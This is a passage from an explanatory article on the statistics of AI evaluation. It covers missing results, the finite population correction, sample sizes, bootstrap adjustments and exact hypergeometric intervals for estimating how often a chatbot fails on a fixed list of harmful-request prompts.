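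Shuffling doesn't help if the team sends all 1,000 prompts at once and stops when 900 answers have come back, because the 100 missing answers are the slowest ones. A refusal is usually short, while a full answer to a harmful request can be long, so the missing answers could contain a large share of the failures.

### Prompts that drop out

Even after a proper draw, some prompts produce no usable result because a content filter blocks the request, the connection times out, the answer hits a length limit, or the scoring program can't read the answer. Dropping these prompts and reducing n is only right if they were lost at random, which is rarely the case.

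In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway models' yes-or-no judgments, 5,965 of 84,088 answers (7.1%) were unreadable. The share was 28.4% for one model and 0.05% for another, and it also varied with the experimental condition. The share of missing answers can also depend on what fills a template's slots. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), one model refused 100% of the prompts that specified White people, 50% of those for Black people and 48% of those for Asian people, so dropping the refusals would have removed White people from that model's comparison.

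Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, could score only 1,700 to 1,746 of their 1,753 test items, because the content filter of Microsoft's Azure cloud service blocked different items depending on how they worded the instructions. They then compared their main methods again on the 1,710 items that passed the filter under all four main sets of instructions, and no accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. This is a good check on the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show how a method would have done on the items the filter blocked for it, because those items have no score for that method in either comparison.

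Many evaluators avoid the problem by giving lost prompts a fixed score, but they disagree on which. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and technical errors as wrong, so that a model can't raise its score by skipping difficult questions. *QuickScope* (2026), which searches benchmarks for questions that models find hard, counts time-outs and unreadable answers as correct, so that the search doesn't pick out questions because of technical faults. The choice barely matters when few prompts are lost. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic tasks, faults in the testing software caused only 0.1% of the 5,823 failed runs. But in *ManagerBench* (2025), one model gave neither of the two permitted answers 44.5% of the time, so the choice matters a great deal there.

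For the chatbot in the running example, a refusal is a pass because the chatbot is supposed to refuse, and so is a block by a filter that also protects real users. A prompt has no result if it times out or if a filter that exists only on the testers' route blocks it. The team should write these rules down before the run, then retry the prompts without a result, by another route if necessary. Replacing them with the next prompts in the shuffled file would keep n at 900, but the sample would still include only prompts that get through.

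### Bounds that need no random draw

The team can allow for missing results without assuming anything about why they are missing. The number of failing prompts on the list, M, is the k failures already seen plus an unknown number among the N − n prompts without a result. That unknown number is at least 0 and at most N − n. So M lies between k and k + N − n, and dividing by N gives

k/N ≤ failure rate ≤ (k + N − n)/N

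For the running example, the limits are 9% and 19%, the same as in the earlier count. They hold for any choice of prompts, including the first 900 lines of the file, where the true rate of 14% does fall between them. They are valid only if N and the scoring are correct and each prompt always passes or always fails.

The limits are (N − n)/N apart, or 1 − f. Each additional result narrows this gap by 1/N, because a failure raises the lower limit and a pass lowers the upper limit. The table compares these limits with the corrected 95% interval for a random draw, again assuming that 10% of the tested prompts fail.

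| Prompts tested, out of 1,000 | Bounds without a random draw | Corrected interval with a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% to 91% | 4.4% to 15.6% |
| 500 | 5% to 55% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| 900 | 9% to 19% | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| 950 | 9.5% to 14.5% | 9.6% to 10.4% |

The bounds are useless at low coverage, where a random draw helps far more than extra tests, but they can be narrow enough to act on at high coverage. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) uses them for a 500-image test in which one model failed to return one answer, so its accuracy was between 51.4% and 51.6%. The true value can't be outside these bounds, so, as the paper notes, they are not confidence intervals.

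*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) shows that dropping missing results instead can overstate the success rate. A length limit cut off 185 of 8,640 answers, and 7,211 of the rest were correct. Accuracy was therefore between 83.5% and 85.6%, and dropping the missing answers gives 85.3%, near the top of that range. The paper also scores the tasks in groups of six, and a group passes only if all six answers are correct. The group pass rate must be between 34.9% and 36.5%, but dropping every incomplete group gives 38.7%. Most of the incomplete groups already contained a wrong answer, so dropping them discarded known failures.

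An evaluator should report the bounds whenever the untested prompts weren't chosen at random. The bounds are also useful after a random draw if they settle the question by themselves. For example, if a company will release the chatbot as long as fewer than 20% of the listed prompts fail, an upper bound of 19% is enough, and a sceptical regulator doesn't have to trust that the draw was random.

When failures are rare, even a small gap in coverage can leave the overall failure rate uncertain by a factor of several. Land and Bartolo tested 98.6% of OLMo's vocabulary and found 191 faulty tokens. If the 705 excluded entries count as untested, the rate for the whole vocabulary is between 0.4% (if none of them are faulty) and 1.8% (if all of them are).

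When a random sample loses a few prompts, the team can combine the two methods, using the bounds for the lost prompts and the corrected interval for those it never drew. Suppose that 30 of the 900 sampled prompts return nothing and 87 of the other 870 fail. If all 30 would have passed, the sample has 87 failures in 900, or 9.7%. If all 30 would have failed, it has 117, or 13.0%. Extending this range by the corrected margin at each end gives 9.1% to 13.7%. Dropping the 30 and treating the other 870 as the whole sample would give 9.3% to 10.7%.

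The 30 lost prompts now cause more uncertainty than the 100 that the team left out at random. Recovering the 30 would return the interval to a width of about 1.2 points. Testing the other 100 instead would leave the bounds 3 points apart, so the team should try to recover the lost prompts first.

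## Computing the corrected standard error and the sample size

Once the team has a complete list and a random draw, it can multiply the usual standard error by √(1 − f). This correction narrowed the running example's interval to 9.4–10.6%. The factor's short derivation explains why textbooks give two slightly different versions of it.

### Where the factor comes from

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Independent draws have zero covariance, so the usual formula adds only the variances. Draws without replacement have a negative covariance, because an early failure leaves fewer failing prompts for later draws.

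Let σ² be the variance of the scores over the whole list, which is p(1 − p), where p is the list's failure rate. Any single draw is equally likely to be any prompt on the list, so its score has variance σ².

To find the covariance, an exercise from the University of Ljubljana uses a neat trick. Imagine that the team keeps drawing until the list runs out. The N scores then add up to M, the number of failing prompts, whatever order they came in. M is a constant, and a constant has zero covariance with everything, including the first score. But the first score's covariance with the total is its covariance with itself, which is σ², plus its covariance with each of the other N − 1 scores. By symmetry, those N − 1 covariances are all equal. Calling each of them c gives

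σ² + (N − 1)c = 0, so c = −σ²/(N − 1)

The team stops after n draws. Its total has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of c, counting each pair in both orders:

variance of the total = nσ² − n(n − 1)σ²/(N − 1)

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the sample's failure rate:

(σ²/n) × (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1)) = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

*Accuracy of estimation of the population mean* (Zuev, 2013) gives the left-hand version, and the Ljubljana exercise gives the right-hand one. Both equal σ²/n for a single draw and zero for a census.

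In the running example, the correlation between any two draws is only −1/999, but it has a large effect because 900 draws make 809,100 ordered pairs. If the list's failure rate is 10%, σ² is 0.09, so the variances add up to 81 and the covariances to about −72.9. Together they come to about 8.1, a tenth of 81. Dividing by 900² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points.

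The same result follows from treating the prompts' results as fixed and only the selection of prompts as random. A formula sheet from Carnegie Mellon University defines an indicator for each prompt that equals 1 if the prompt is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The indicator's variance is f(1 − f). As f approaches 1, each prompt is almost certain to be in the sample, so very little randomness remains to cause an error.

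### Two forms of the same correction

Nobody knows σ² before finishing the list, so the team has to estimate it from the sample. The usual estimate is the sample variance s², which adds up the squared distances from the sample's own mean and divides by n − 1. When the draws are without replacement, s² is on average slightly larger than σ²: it averages σ²N/(N − 1), the variance the list would have if one divided by N − 1 instead of N. Substituting this into the formula cancels the N − 1:

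(s²/n) × (N − n)/N = (1 − f) × s²/n

So the factor (N − n)/(N − 1) belongs with a variance that has divisor N, and 1 − f belongs with the sample variance that has divisor n − 1. For a failure rate, s² equals p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1), where p̂ is the observed rate, so the formula to use is

standard error = √((1 − f) × p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1))

With hundreds of prompts, using n instead of n − 1 makes no visible difference.

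Combining s² with (N − n)/(N − 1) makes the variance too large by a factor of N/(N − 1). The excess is about 0.1% for a list of 1,000 prompts and 10% for the 11 companies in the Ljubljana exercise. Combining σ² with 1 − f makes the variance too small, by about 9% for the companies. These mistakes are easy to make, and the exercise uses the symbol σ̂² for two estimates that differ by a factor of N/(N − 1).

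Omitting the square root causes a much larger error. Vrbik, in *Finite Populations, and Choosing a Sample Size*, uses the name "finite population correction factor" for √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which multiplies the standard error. SAS's *Introduction to Survey Sampling and Analysis Procedures*, part of the manual for a statistics package, uses the same name for 1 − f, which multiplies the variance. If the team multiplied its standard error by 0.1 instead of √0.1, it would report ±0.2 points instead of ±0.6.

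### The running example and the 5% rule

The 100 untested prompts provide a rough check on the running example's corrected standard error of 0.32 points. The team already knows about 90 failures, so any error in its estimate for the whole list comes from misjudging how many untested prompts would fail. The best guess is 10. If each untested prompt has a 10% chance of failing, the count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3 prompts. The 10% is itself uncertain by one percentage point, which adds an error of one prompt across the 100. Together, these give √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 prompts, or 0.316% of the list of 1,000.

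The corrected interval still relies on the bell curve, which is a good approximation here but a poor one when the sample contains only a few failures.

The next table shows how much the correction matters at different sampling fractions. The third column gives the number of independent draws needed to match the precision of testing that fraction of a 1,000-prompt list. The last column shows how often a "95%" interval would contain the list's true failure rate if the team left out the correction, assuming the estimates follow a bell curve.

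| Sampling fraction f | √(1 − f) | Equivalent independent draws | Coverage without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 53 | 95.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.949 | 111 | 96.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.894 | 250 | 97.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 3,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.90 | 0.316 | 9,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.224 | 19,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.100 | 99,000 | almost 100% |

The top row shows why a common rule of thumb lets surveys ignore the correction up to a sampling fraction of 5%. At that fraction, the correction would reduce a margin of ±2.00 points to ±1.95, which few readers would notice. Chromy attributes the 5% limit to Cochran's textbook, and Runestone Academy states it as a population more than 20 times the size of the sample. ReStore, an online resource on research methods, makes the same point using the standard error, which falls by 0.5% for a sample of 1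 in 100, by 5% for 1 in 10 and by about 30% for 1 in 2. Nane and Kooijman (2018), in *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations*, cite another textbook for a looser threshold of 10%.

The 5% rule means that the correction is optional when the sample is less than 5% of the population. Vrbik lists a sampling fraction of at least 5% as one of three conditions for using the correction, along with a known, fixed population and draws without replacement. But the formula is just as valid at 3% as at 90% if the other two conditions hold. Leaving it out at a low fraction is harmless because the interval becomes only slightly too wide.

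### Checking the formula on MMLU

Lin and colleagues, who tested six open models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, also calculated how closely a random subset would have estimated each model's full score. For each model and subset size, they computed the exact distribution of the error over all possible subsets, then found the margin that 95% of subsets stay within. The table compares these margins, averaged over the six models, with the margins from the two formulas at an accuracy of 60%. All margins are in percentage points.

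| Questions in the subset | Share of MMLU | Usual formula | Corrected formula | Actual 95% error, average | Guaranteed half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.8% | ±6.07 | ±6.02 | 5.85 | 8.51 |
| 500 | 3.6% | ±4.29 | ±4.22 | 4.10 | 5.96 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | ±3.04 | ±2.93 | 2.86 | 4.14 |
| 2,000 | 14.2% | ±2.15 | ±1.99 | 1.94 | 2.81 |
| 5,000 | 35.6% | ±1.36 | ±1.09 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 71.2% | ±0.96 | ±0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

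At 10,000 questions, the usual formula gives nearly double the actual error, while the corrected one is off by 0.02 points. Most of the remaining difference comes from assuming 60% accuracy for every model, when their accuracies ranged from 45% to 74%. Applying the corrected formula to each model's accuracy and averaging the results gives 0.50 points at 10,000 questions, the same as the reported figure. For the other sizes, this average is within about 0.03 points of the actual error.

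The agreement is not very surprising, because once a model has answered every question, the error of a random subset depends only on the number of questions, the number of correct answers and the size of the subset. The comparison therefore confirms the algebra and the bell-curve approximation, but no feature of MMLU, including the large differences between subjects, could have made it fail.

The last column is a margin that Lin and colleagues prove will hold at least 95% of the time, whatever the model's accuracy and without using a bell curve:

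half-width = √((1 − f) × ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

The guarantee contains the same 1 − f, but it gives wider intervals than the corrected formula. The half-widths in the table are about 1.4 times what the corrected formula gives at 50% accuracy, where that formula's intervals are widest. At most 0.7% of subsets fell outside them, though the guarantee allows 5%. The ratio is larger for low failure rates, because the guarantee does not use the fact that most prompts pass. In the running example, it gives ±1.43 points instead of ±0.62.

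The proof assumes that the questions could be the start of an infinite sequence whose order carries no information. An older inequality by Serfling, which Lin and colleagues quote, assumes only a random draw from a fixed list. It replaces 1 − f with 1 − (n − 1)/N, which changes the guarantee in the running example to ±1.44.

Subsets drawn from a benchmark to measure error already have the smaller, finite-population spread. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) accounts for this when it adjusts error bars for tests that contain many variants of a few problems. The study compared the spread of scores on such tests with the spread on tests of 100 different problems, but the latter was already reduced because the 100 were drawn without replacement. It therefore multiplied the usual, uncorrected standard error by a factor derived for an infinite pool rather than by the measured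 ratio of the two spreads. For ten problems with ten variants each, this gave a standard error of 9.4 points, against a measured 9.2.

### Choosing the number of prompts

To plan a test, the team chooses the largest margin it would accept, E, and works backwards. Without the correction, the number of prompts needed for a 95% interval is

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E²

With the correction, the variance after n prompts is (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n. Setting this equal to p(1 − p)/n₀ and solving for n gives

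n = n₀/(1 + n₀/N)

For a margin of ±1 point at a failure rate of 10%, n₀ is 3.8416 × 0.09/0.0001, or about 3,457. For the list of 1,000 prompts, n is 3,457/4.457, or about 776. The usual formula therefore gives a sample more than three times the size of the list, although testing about three-quarters of the list is enough. Vrbik advises always rounding up, since rounding down would give a margin slightly wider than intended.

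| Margin wanted, at a 10% failure rate | Prompts from an unlimited population | Prompts from the list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 | 122 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 464 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 776 |
| ±0.5 points | 13,830 | 933 |
| ±0.25 points | 55,320 | 983 |

Longer lists need larger samples for the same precision, but the increase soon levels off. In the Ljubljana exercise, sampling 6 of 11 companies is as precise as sampling about 11 of 100, or 12 of an unlimited number. For the chatbot, estimating the failure rate to within ±1 point takes 776 prompts from a list of 1,000, 2,570 from a list of 10,000 and 3,342 from a list of 100,000.

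The formula requires a guess at the failure rate, which the test is meant to measure. The cautious guess is 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there. This guess raises n₀ from 3,458 to 9,604 for an unlimited population, but raises the requirement only from 776 to 906 for the list of 1,000. A team that has no idea of the failure rate can therefore plan for 906 prompts and still be sure of its margin.

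Eliminating the margin of error with a census takes fewer extra prompts than most evaluators would expect from experience with larger populations. Each extra prompt usually adds less precision than the one before, but near the end of a list each adds more. In the running example, going from 700 prompts to 800 reduces the margin from ±1.22 points to ±0.93, going from 800 to 900 reduces it to ±0.62, and testing the last 100 reduces it to zero. The margin is still ±0.19 points after 990 prompts, so the last ten account for a disproportionate share of that final reduction.

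A team that plans for a margin of ±1 point would leave 224 prompts untested, and running them would add 29% to its costs. A margin of ±0.5 points would leave only 67, which would add 7%. If all the prompts cost about the same, the team might as well run those last 67, because it would then no longer have to justify its random sampling or the normal approximation. Stopping early makes more sense when each answer needs an expensive human grader, or when the model's answers change between runs and the team would do better to spend the money on repeating prompts.

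Larger benchmarks allow greater savings. Lin and colleagues point out that running 5,000 MMLU questions costs 35.6% as much as a full run, if every question costs the same, and guarantees a score within 1.54 points of the full-benchmark score. A team that assumes sampling error follows a bell curve and wants ±1 point whatever the model's accuracy needs 5,704 questions, or 41% of the benchmark, rather than the 9,604 it would calculate without the correction.

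### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators often want to know whether one model fails less often than another. If both models run the same prompts, the team should take the difference on each prompt and treat those differences as the data. Each difference d is 1 if only the new model fails, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they get the same result. The average of the differences is the change in the failure rate, and its standard error has the same form as before:

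standard error = √((1 − f) × s²/n)

where s² is now the sample variance of the differences.

Suppose the team patches the chatbot and runs the patched version on the same 900 prompts. The old version failed on 90 and the patched version fails on 80. Both fail on 64, only the old version fails on 26, and only the patched version fails on 16. The failure rate has fallen by 10/900, or 1.1 percentage points.

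The 42 prompts where the versions disagree supply nearly all the variance, and s² is 0.0466. The usual standard error is √(0.0466/900), or 0.72 points, which gives an interval from a 2.5-point fall in the failure rate to a 0.3-point rise. The corrected standard error is 0.23 points, which gives an interval from a 1.6-point fall to a 0.7-point fall. The patch has therefore reduced failures on this list. For similar prompts outside the list, the wider interval applies, and because it includes zero, it remains unclear whether the patch would reduce failures there.

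Treating the two results as separate samples would widen the usual margin for the difference from ±1.4 points to ±2.7, because the calculation would not account for the two versions' tendency to fail on the same prompts.

Lin and colleagues note that their guarantee also covers paired differences. But a difference can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, so the half-width doubles. In this example it would be about ±2.9 points, too wide to show that the patch had helped.

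*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* uses corrected paired differences to compare a model with itself. The researchers ran Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on search tasks under five limits on how much text it could accumulate, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. They drew 189 of 1,909 tasks without replacement, ran each task once at every limit, and calculated a one-sided 95% lower bound for the gain from each increase. The bound was above zero for the first three increases but 4.5 points below zero for the last, from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the researchers placed the plateau at 112,000.

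With a tenth of the tasks tested, the correction reduced the standard errors by only 5%. Even if the differences had varied as much as they possibly could, this would have moved the bounds by about 0.6 points, so it can't have decided the result at the last step. (Since each task ran only once, the factor also shrank the run-to-run variation, which it should leave alone.)

### Why the ordinary bootstrap leaves the correction out

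*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* computed its standard errors with the bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data. To bootstrap the running example, the team would draw 900 results with replacement from its 900 results, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would calculate the failure rate in that sample, repeat the draw and calculation thousands of times, and use the standard deviation of the rates as the standard error.

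Bootstrap resampling imitates independent draws from an unlimited population that looks like the sample, so the size of the list doesn't enter the calculation. For the running example, the bootstrap standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/900), or 1.00 percentage point, the same as the usual formula gives. More resamples would only bring the result closer to this figure.

Nane and Kooijman demonstrated the problem on 6,224 research articles from Delft University of Technology, treating them as the whole population. Of these articles, 13.7% were among the 10% most cited in their field. With samples of 1,000 articles, ordinary bootstrap 95% intervals for this share contained the true value between 97.9% and 99.1% of the time, depending on the type of interval. They also bootstrapped all 6,224 articles to estimate the average citation score. The intervals still had a clearly positive width, even though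 they knew that average exactly.

The simplest way to correct the bootstrap standard error of an average or a failure rate is to multiply it by √(1 − f). The agent study used √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is practically the same for samples of that size. Many evaluators never calculate a standard error and instead use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled rates as their interval. They can correct this interval by multiplying the distance between each end and the observed rate by √(1 − f).

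Some bootstraps include the correction from the start. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes one that copies every result N/n times to form an artificial population of size N, then draws samples of n from it without replacement. If the team had tested 500 of its 1,000 prompts, it would copy each result twice and draw 500 of the 1,000 copies for each sample.

With 900 prompts tested, N/n is 1.11, which isn't a whole number, so the artificial population can't be built by copying every result the same number of times. One option is to keep one copy of each result and add 100 more at random. But the random choice of those 100 adds variation, which makes the standard error about 0.42 points instead of 0.32. The team can remove the excess by comparing each resampled rate with the failure rate of the artificial population it came from, instead of with the original 10%.

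Another option in the same work is to switch between rounding N/n up and down, in proportions that give the right standard error. In the running example, this means making two copies of each result in a fifth of the resamples and one copy in the rest. With one copy, drawing 900 from 900 always gives a failure rate of exactly 10%, so four-fifths of the resampled rates are identical. The standard deviation of all the resampled rates is right, but an interval based on their percentiles would be about ±0.8 points instead of ±0.6. For a plain failure rate, multiplying by √(1 − f) is easier and more accurate. The artificial population is more useful for complicated scores that have no simple formula.

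A 2026 guide to the bootstrap for language models from the job-search company Indeed explicitly assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the target distribution and "not the full population". Indeed's engineers applied the method to the 1,351 mathematics and 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, treating each subject's questions as a sample from a hypothetical larger set. Asking the model Qwen 3 8B for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy in biology by 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.3. If the claim were only about those 717 questions, they would be a census, and the only error left to estimate would be the variation between the model's five runs on each question.

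Statistical software doesn't add the correction automatically. SAS's survey procedures include it in their bootstrap only if the user supplies the sampling rate or the population total, and they omit it for some other methods, such as the jackknife. The team can check whether an evaluation tool takes the length of the prompt list or the share tested as an input. If it takes neither, its intervals can't include the correction.

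## Exact intervals when failures are rare or absent

When failures are rare, the bell curve behind the corrected interval can give impossible results. Suppose the chatbot fails on 9 of the 900 tested prompts instead of 90. The corrected formula gives a standard error of 0.105 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0.79% to 1.21%. But nine failures on a list of 1,000 prompts mean the rate is at least 0.9%, so the part of the interval below 0.9% is impossible. If the chatbot fails on none of the 900, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the team had tested all 1,000 prompts.

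The interval also misses the true rate too often. Suppose exactly two of the 1,000 prompts fail. A random draw of 900 includes both 81% of the time. In the other 19% of draws, the team sees one failure or none, and the interval's upper limit is below two failing prompts. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only 81% of draws.

### Small samples from an unlimited population

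Ordinary error bars have the same faults on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* gives the example of a 20-question tool-use test where some of the usual intervals extend past 100% and others have zero width.

To measure how often such intervals fail, the researchers picked 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then calculated intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. The usual intervals contained it much less often than their stated coverage, though the gap narrowed as the number of questions increased. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

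The paper considers three replacements. The Wilson interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The standard error is calculated separately for each possible rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes rates that make the observed count too unlikely under the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count in independent draws. A Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every rate as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. The researchers recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson is usually wider than necessary. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size.

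The simulation is less informative about rare failures than about small samples, because it averages over success rates from 0% to 100%, and few of the simulated models fail 1% of the time or less. It also favors the Bayesian intervals, because their prior is the same uniform distribution of rates that generated the data. In further tests with other distributions, their coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the usual intervals.

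All three replacements still assume independent draws from an infinite population. For 9 failures in 900, Clopper–Pearson gives 0.46% to 1.9%, and the other two give 0.53% to 1.9%. These intervals are sensible for the wider-population rate. For the rate among the 1,000 listed prompts, they include failure totals below the nine already found and totals as high as 18, which would require as many failures in the 100 untested prompts as in the 900 tested ones.

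### The hypergeometric interval

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each count when drawing without replacement. If M of the N listed prompts fail, the probability that a random sample of n includes exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the samples with k failing and n − k passing prompts, and the bottom line counts all possible samples.

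The team knows k and wants M, so it tries every possible M. It drops a value of M if a list with that many failing prompts would produce k or fewer failures in at most 2.5% of samples, or k or more failures in at most 2.5% of samples. The values that remain form the hypergeometric interval. The team drops the true M in at most 5% of samples, so coverage is at least 95% for every list. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, call this standard method "pivoting the c.d.f."

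With 9 failures in 900 tested prompts, M is at least 9. It could be exactly 9, because a random draw would then include all nine failing prompts 39% of the time. The table shows how to find the upper limit.

| Failing prompts on the list (M) | Failures among the 100 untested | Chance of 9 or fewer in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 65.3% |
| 11 | 2 | 30.3% |
| 12 | 3 | 11.0% |
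| 13 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 14 | 5 | 0.9% |

The chance first drops below 2.5% at M = 14, so the interval runs from 9 to 13 failing prompts, or 0.9% to 1.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is more than three times as wide.

The interval is lopsided, with the best estimate of M, 10, one above the lower limit and three below the upper. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) uses general bounds on the distribution's tails to derive intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus a margin", which are symmetric around the estimate. To reach 13, such an interval would have to start at 7, and the team would then have to cut off the impossible values by hand.

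With more failures, the exact and normal intervals nearly agree. For the original 90 failures in 900, the exact hypergeometric interval is 94 to 107 failing prompts, and the corrected normal interval is 94 to 106.

The Bayesian interval is also easy to adapt to a finite list. The team predicts how many of the 100 untested prompts fail and adds the 9 failures it has seen, instead of reporting a rate for an unlimited population. If the team starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the 95% range for the total number of failures is again 9 to 13.

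### What "no failures found" supports

Suppose all 900 tested prompts pass. If one prompt on the list fails, the draw leaves it out 10% of the time. If two fail, the draw leaves out both 1% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore one failing prompt, or 0.1%. The binomial limit, which solves (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰ = 0.05, is 0.33%. The binomial limit still applies to the wider population, and testing all 1,000 prompts without a failure would only reduce it to 0.30%.

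So the team can say with 95% confidence that at most one listed prompt fails, but it can't say with 95% confidence that none do. To rule out a single failing prompt, it must leave that prompt out of the sample no more than 5% of the time, which means testing 950 of the 1,000. (At 950, the chance of missing it is exactly 5%. Bartroff and colleagues' rule drops a value of M at exactly the limit. A rule that keeps it would require 951.)

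The next table gives the smallest sample with no failures that supports each claim about the list, and the number of independent draws needed to rule out the same rate in an unlimited population.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean prompts needed from the list of 1,000 | Clean independent draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts fail | 950 | 2,995 |
| At most 1 fails | 777 | 1,497 |
| At most 2 fail | 631 | 998 |
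| At most 4 fail | 450 | 598 |
| At most 9 fail | 258 | 299 |

Accounting for the finite list barely changes the number of tests needed for the weakest claim, but it reduces the number needed for the strongest by more than two-thirds. The strongest claim still takes many tests, and ruling out even one failing prompt requires 173 more than ruling out two.

Here, "95% confidence" means that if a failing prompt exists, a test of 950 prompts will find it 95% of the time. The probability that the list is clean also depends on how likely that was before the test. If the team initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, a sample of 900 with no failures makes the probability of a clean list about 90%. A team whose earlier models all had a few failing prompts should assign a lower probability.

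If the team picked the 900 prompts by hand, clean results show only that between 0 and 100 of the listed prompts fail.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories use the same hypergeometric probabilities in acceptance sampling, but to make a decision instead of an estimate. An inspector tests a random sample from a delivery, known as a lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than an agreed number of defects. The inspector therefore has to consider both the risk of accepting a bad lot and the risk of rejecting a good one.

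Suppose a company will release the chatbot only if at most one of the 1,000 prompts fails, and it wants a chatbot with two failing prompts to pass less than 5% of the time. The company can meet the 5% limit by running 777 prompts and allowing no failures, but it will then reject a chatbot with exactly one failing prompt 78% of the time, even though that chatbot meets the standard. If the company instead runs 975 prompts, which is 198 more, and allows one failure, it never rejects a chatbot that meets the standard, and one with two failing prompts still passes less than 5% of the time.

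Testing a fixed percentage of every prompt list gives very uneven protection. Suppose 1% of the prompts fail, and a team tests a tenth of the list and allows no failures. A list of 100 prompts passes 90% of the time, a list of 1,000 passes 35% of the time, and a list of 10,000 passes about once in 40,000 tries. The team's ability to rule out a given failure rate depends mostly on how many prompts it tests, rather than on their share of the list. But ruling out even a single failing prompt with 95% confidence requires testing 95% of a list of any length.

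*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same procedure to a language model's output. Its system asks a model whether each document in a database meets a condition, such as being about baseball, and saves money by reusing earlier answers to related questions. Some reused answers are wrong, so the system draws a random sample from each group of documents it has provisionally accepted, asks the model the new question about each sampled document, and calculates exact hypergeometric bounds. If a group falls short of the required precision, the system has the model check every document in it, just as a factory inspects every item in a rejected lot.

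On large labelled collections, this reduced the number of model calls by a factor of 2.4 to 15.4. The system calculates several bounds for each query, so Tran-Truong and colleagues divide the 5% allowance for error among them to ensure that all the bounds hold at once at least 95% of the time. An AI team that wants a separate limit for each of its 20 request types would also need to divide its allowance.

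Tran-Truong and colleagues plan their samples with a simpler formula that treats the draws as independent. For the claim that at most 9 of 1,000 prompts fail, it gives a sample of 299 prompts when 258 would be enough. The final bounds are still exact, so the only drawback is a few unnecessary tests.

### The cost of whole numbers

The exact interval usually has more than 95% coverage, because the count of failures can only be a whole number. In the earlier table, the chance falls from 3.3% to 0.9% as M rises from 13 to 14, so no value of M gives exactly 2.5%. If 10 prompts on the list fail, the interval contains the true number in 98.8% of samples. If two fail, its coverage is 99%, compared with 81% for the corrected normal interval. The exact interval is therefore slightly wider than it needs to be.

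Part of the waste is easy to avoid when failures are rare. The standard method reserves 2.5% for the risk that the lower limit is too high. In the example, that risk is zero because the lower limit is the nine failures already counted. A team that assigns the whole 5% to the upper limit gets an interval of 9 to 12 failures instead of 9 to 13. The team must choose this approach before seeing the results. The drawback is that the lower limit can never be above the observed count, which is a loss when failures are common.

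Bartroff and colleagues have a more general remedy. For each M, they find the shortest range of counts that has at least 95% probability, and they keep M if the observed count is in its range. When this would leave gaps among the kept values of M, they shift some of the ranges to close them. They prove that, with rare exceptions, the resulting intervals have the smallest possible average length among intervals that treat failures and passes alike. For 9 failures in 900, the method also gives 9 to 12.

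The new intervals are only modestly shorter than the standard ones. On a list of 500, they contained 200 to 260 fewer values in total, summed over every count a sample could produce. A sample of 100 can produce 101 different counts, so each interval was shorter by two or three values on average, when the average interval contained about 71. For a sample of 450, the average reduction was about half a value. The method's greater advantage is its speed compared with W. Wang's earlier procedure for shortening exact intervals. For a sample of 500 from a list of 1,000, Wang's procedure took 250 minutes and the new one took less than a second.

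*Shortest Fixed-Width Confidence Intervals for a Bounded Parameter* (Bartroff and Chakraborty, 2025) covers the case where a regulation or survey manual sets the maximum width in advance. Its "Push" method gives every possible count an interval of the same width and raises the lower end as fast as the required coverage allows. If the method fails at a given width, no set of intervals of that width can achieve the required coverage, provided that neither end may fall as the count rises. An evaluator could use the method to find the narrowest margin that a planned test can guarantee.

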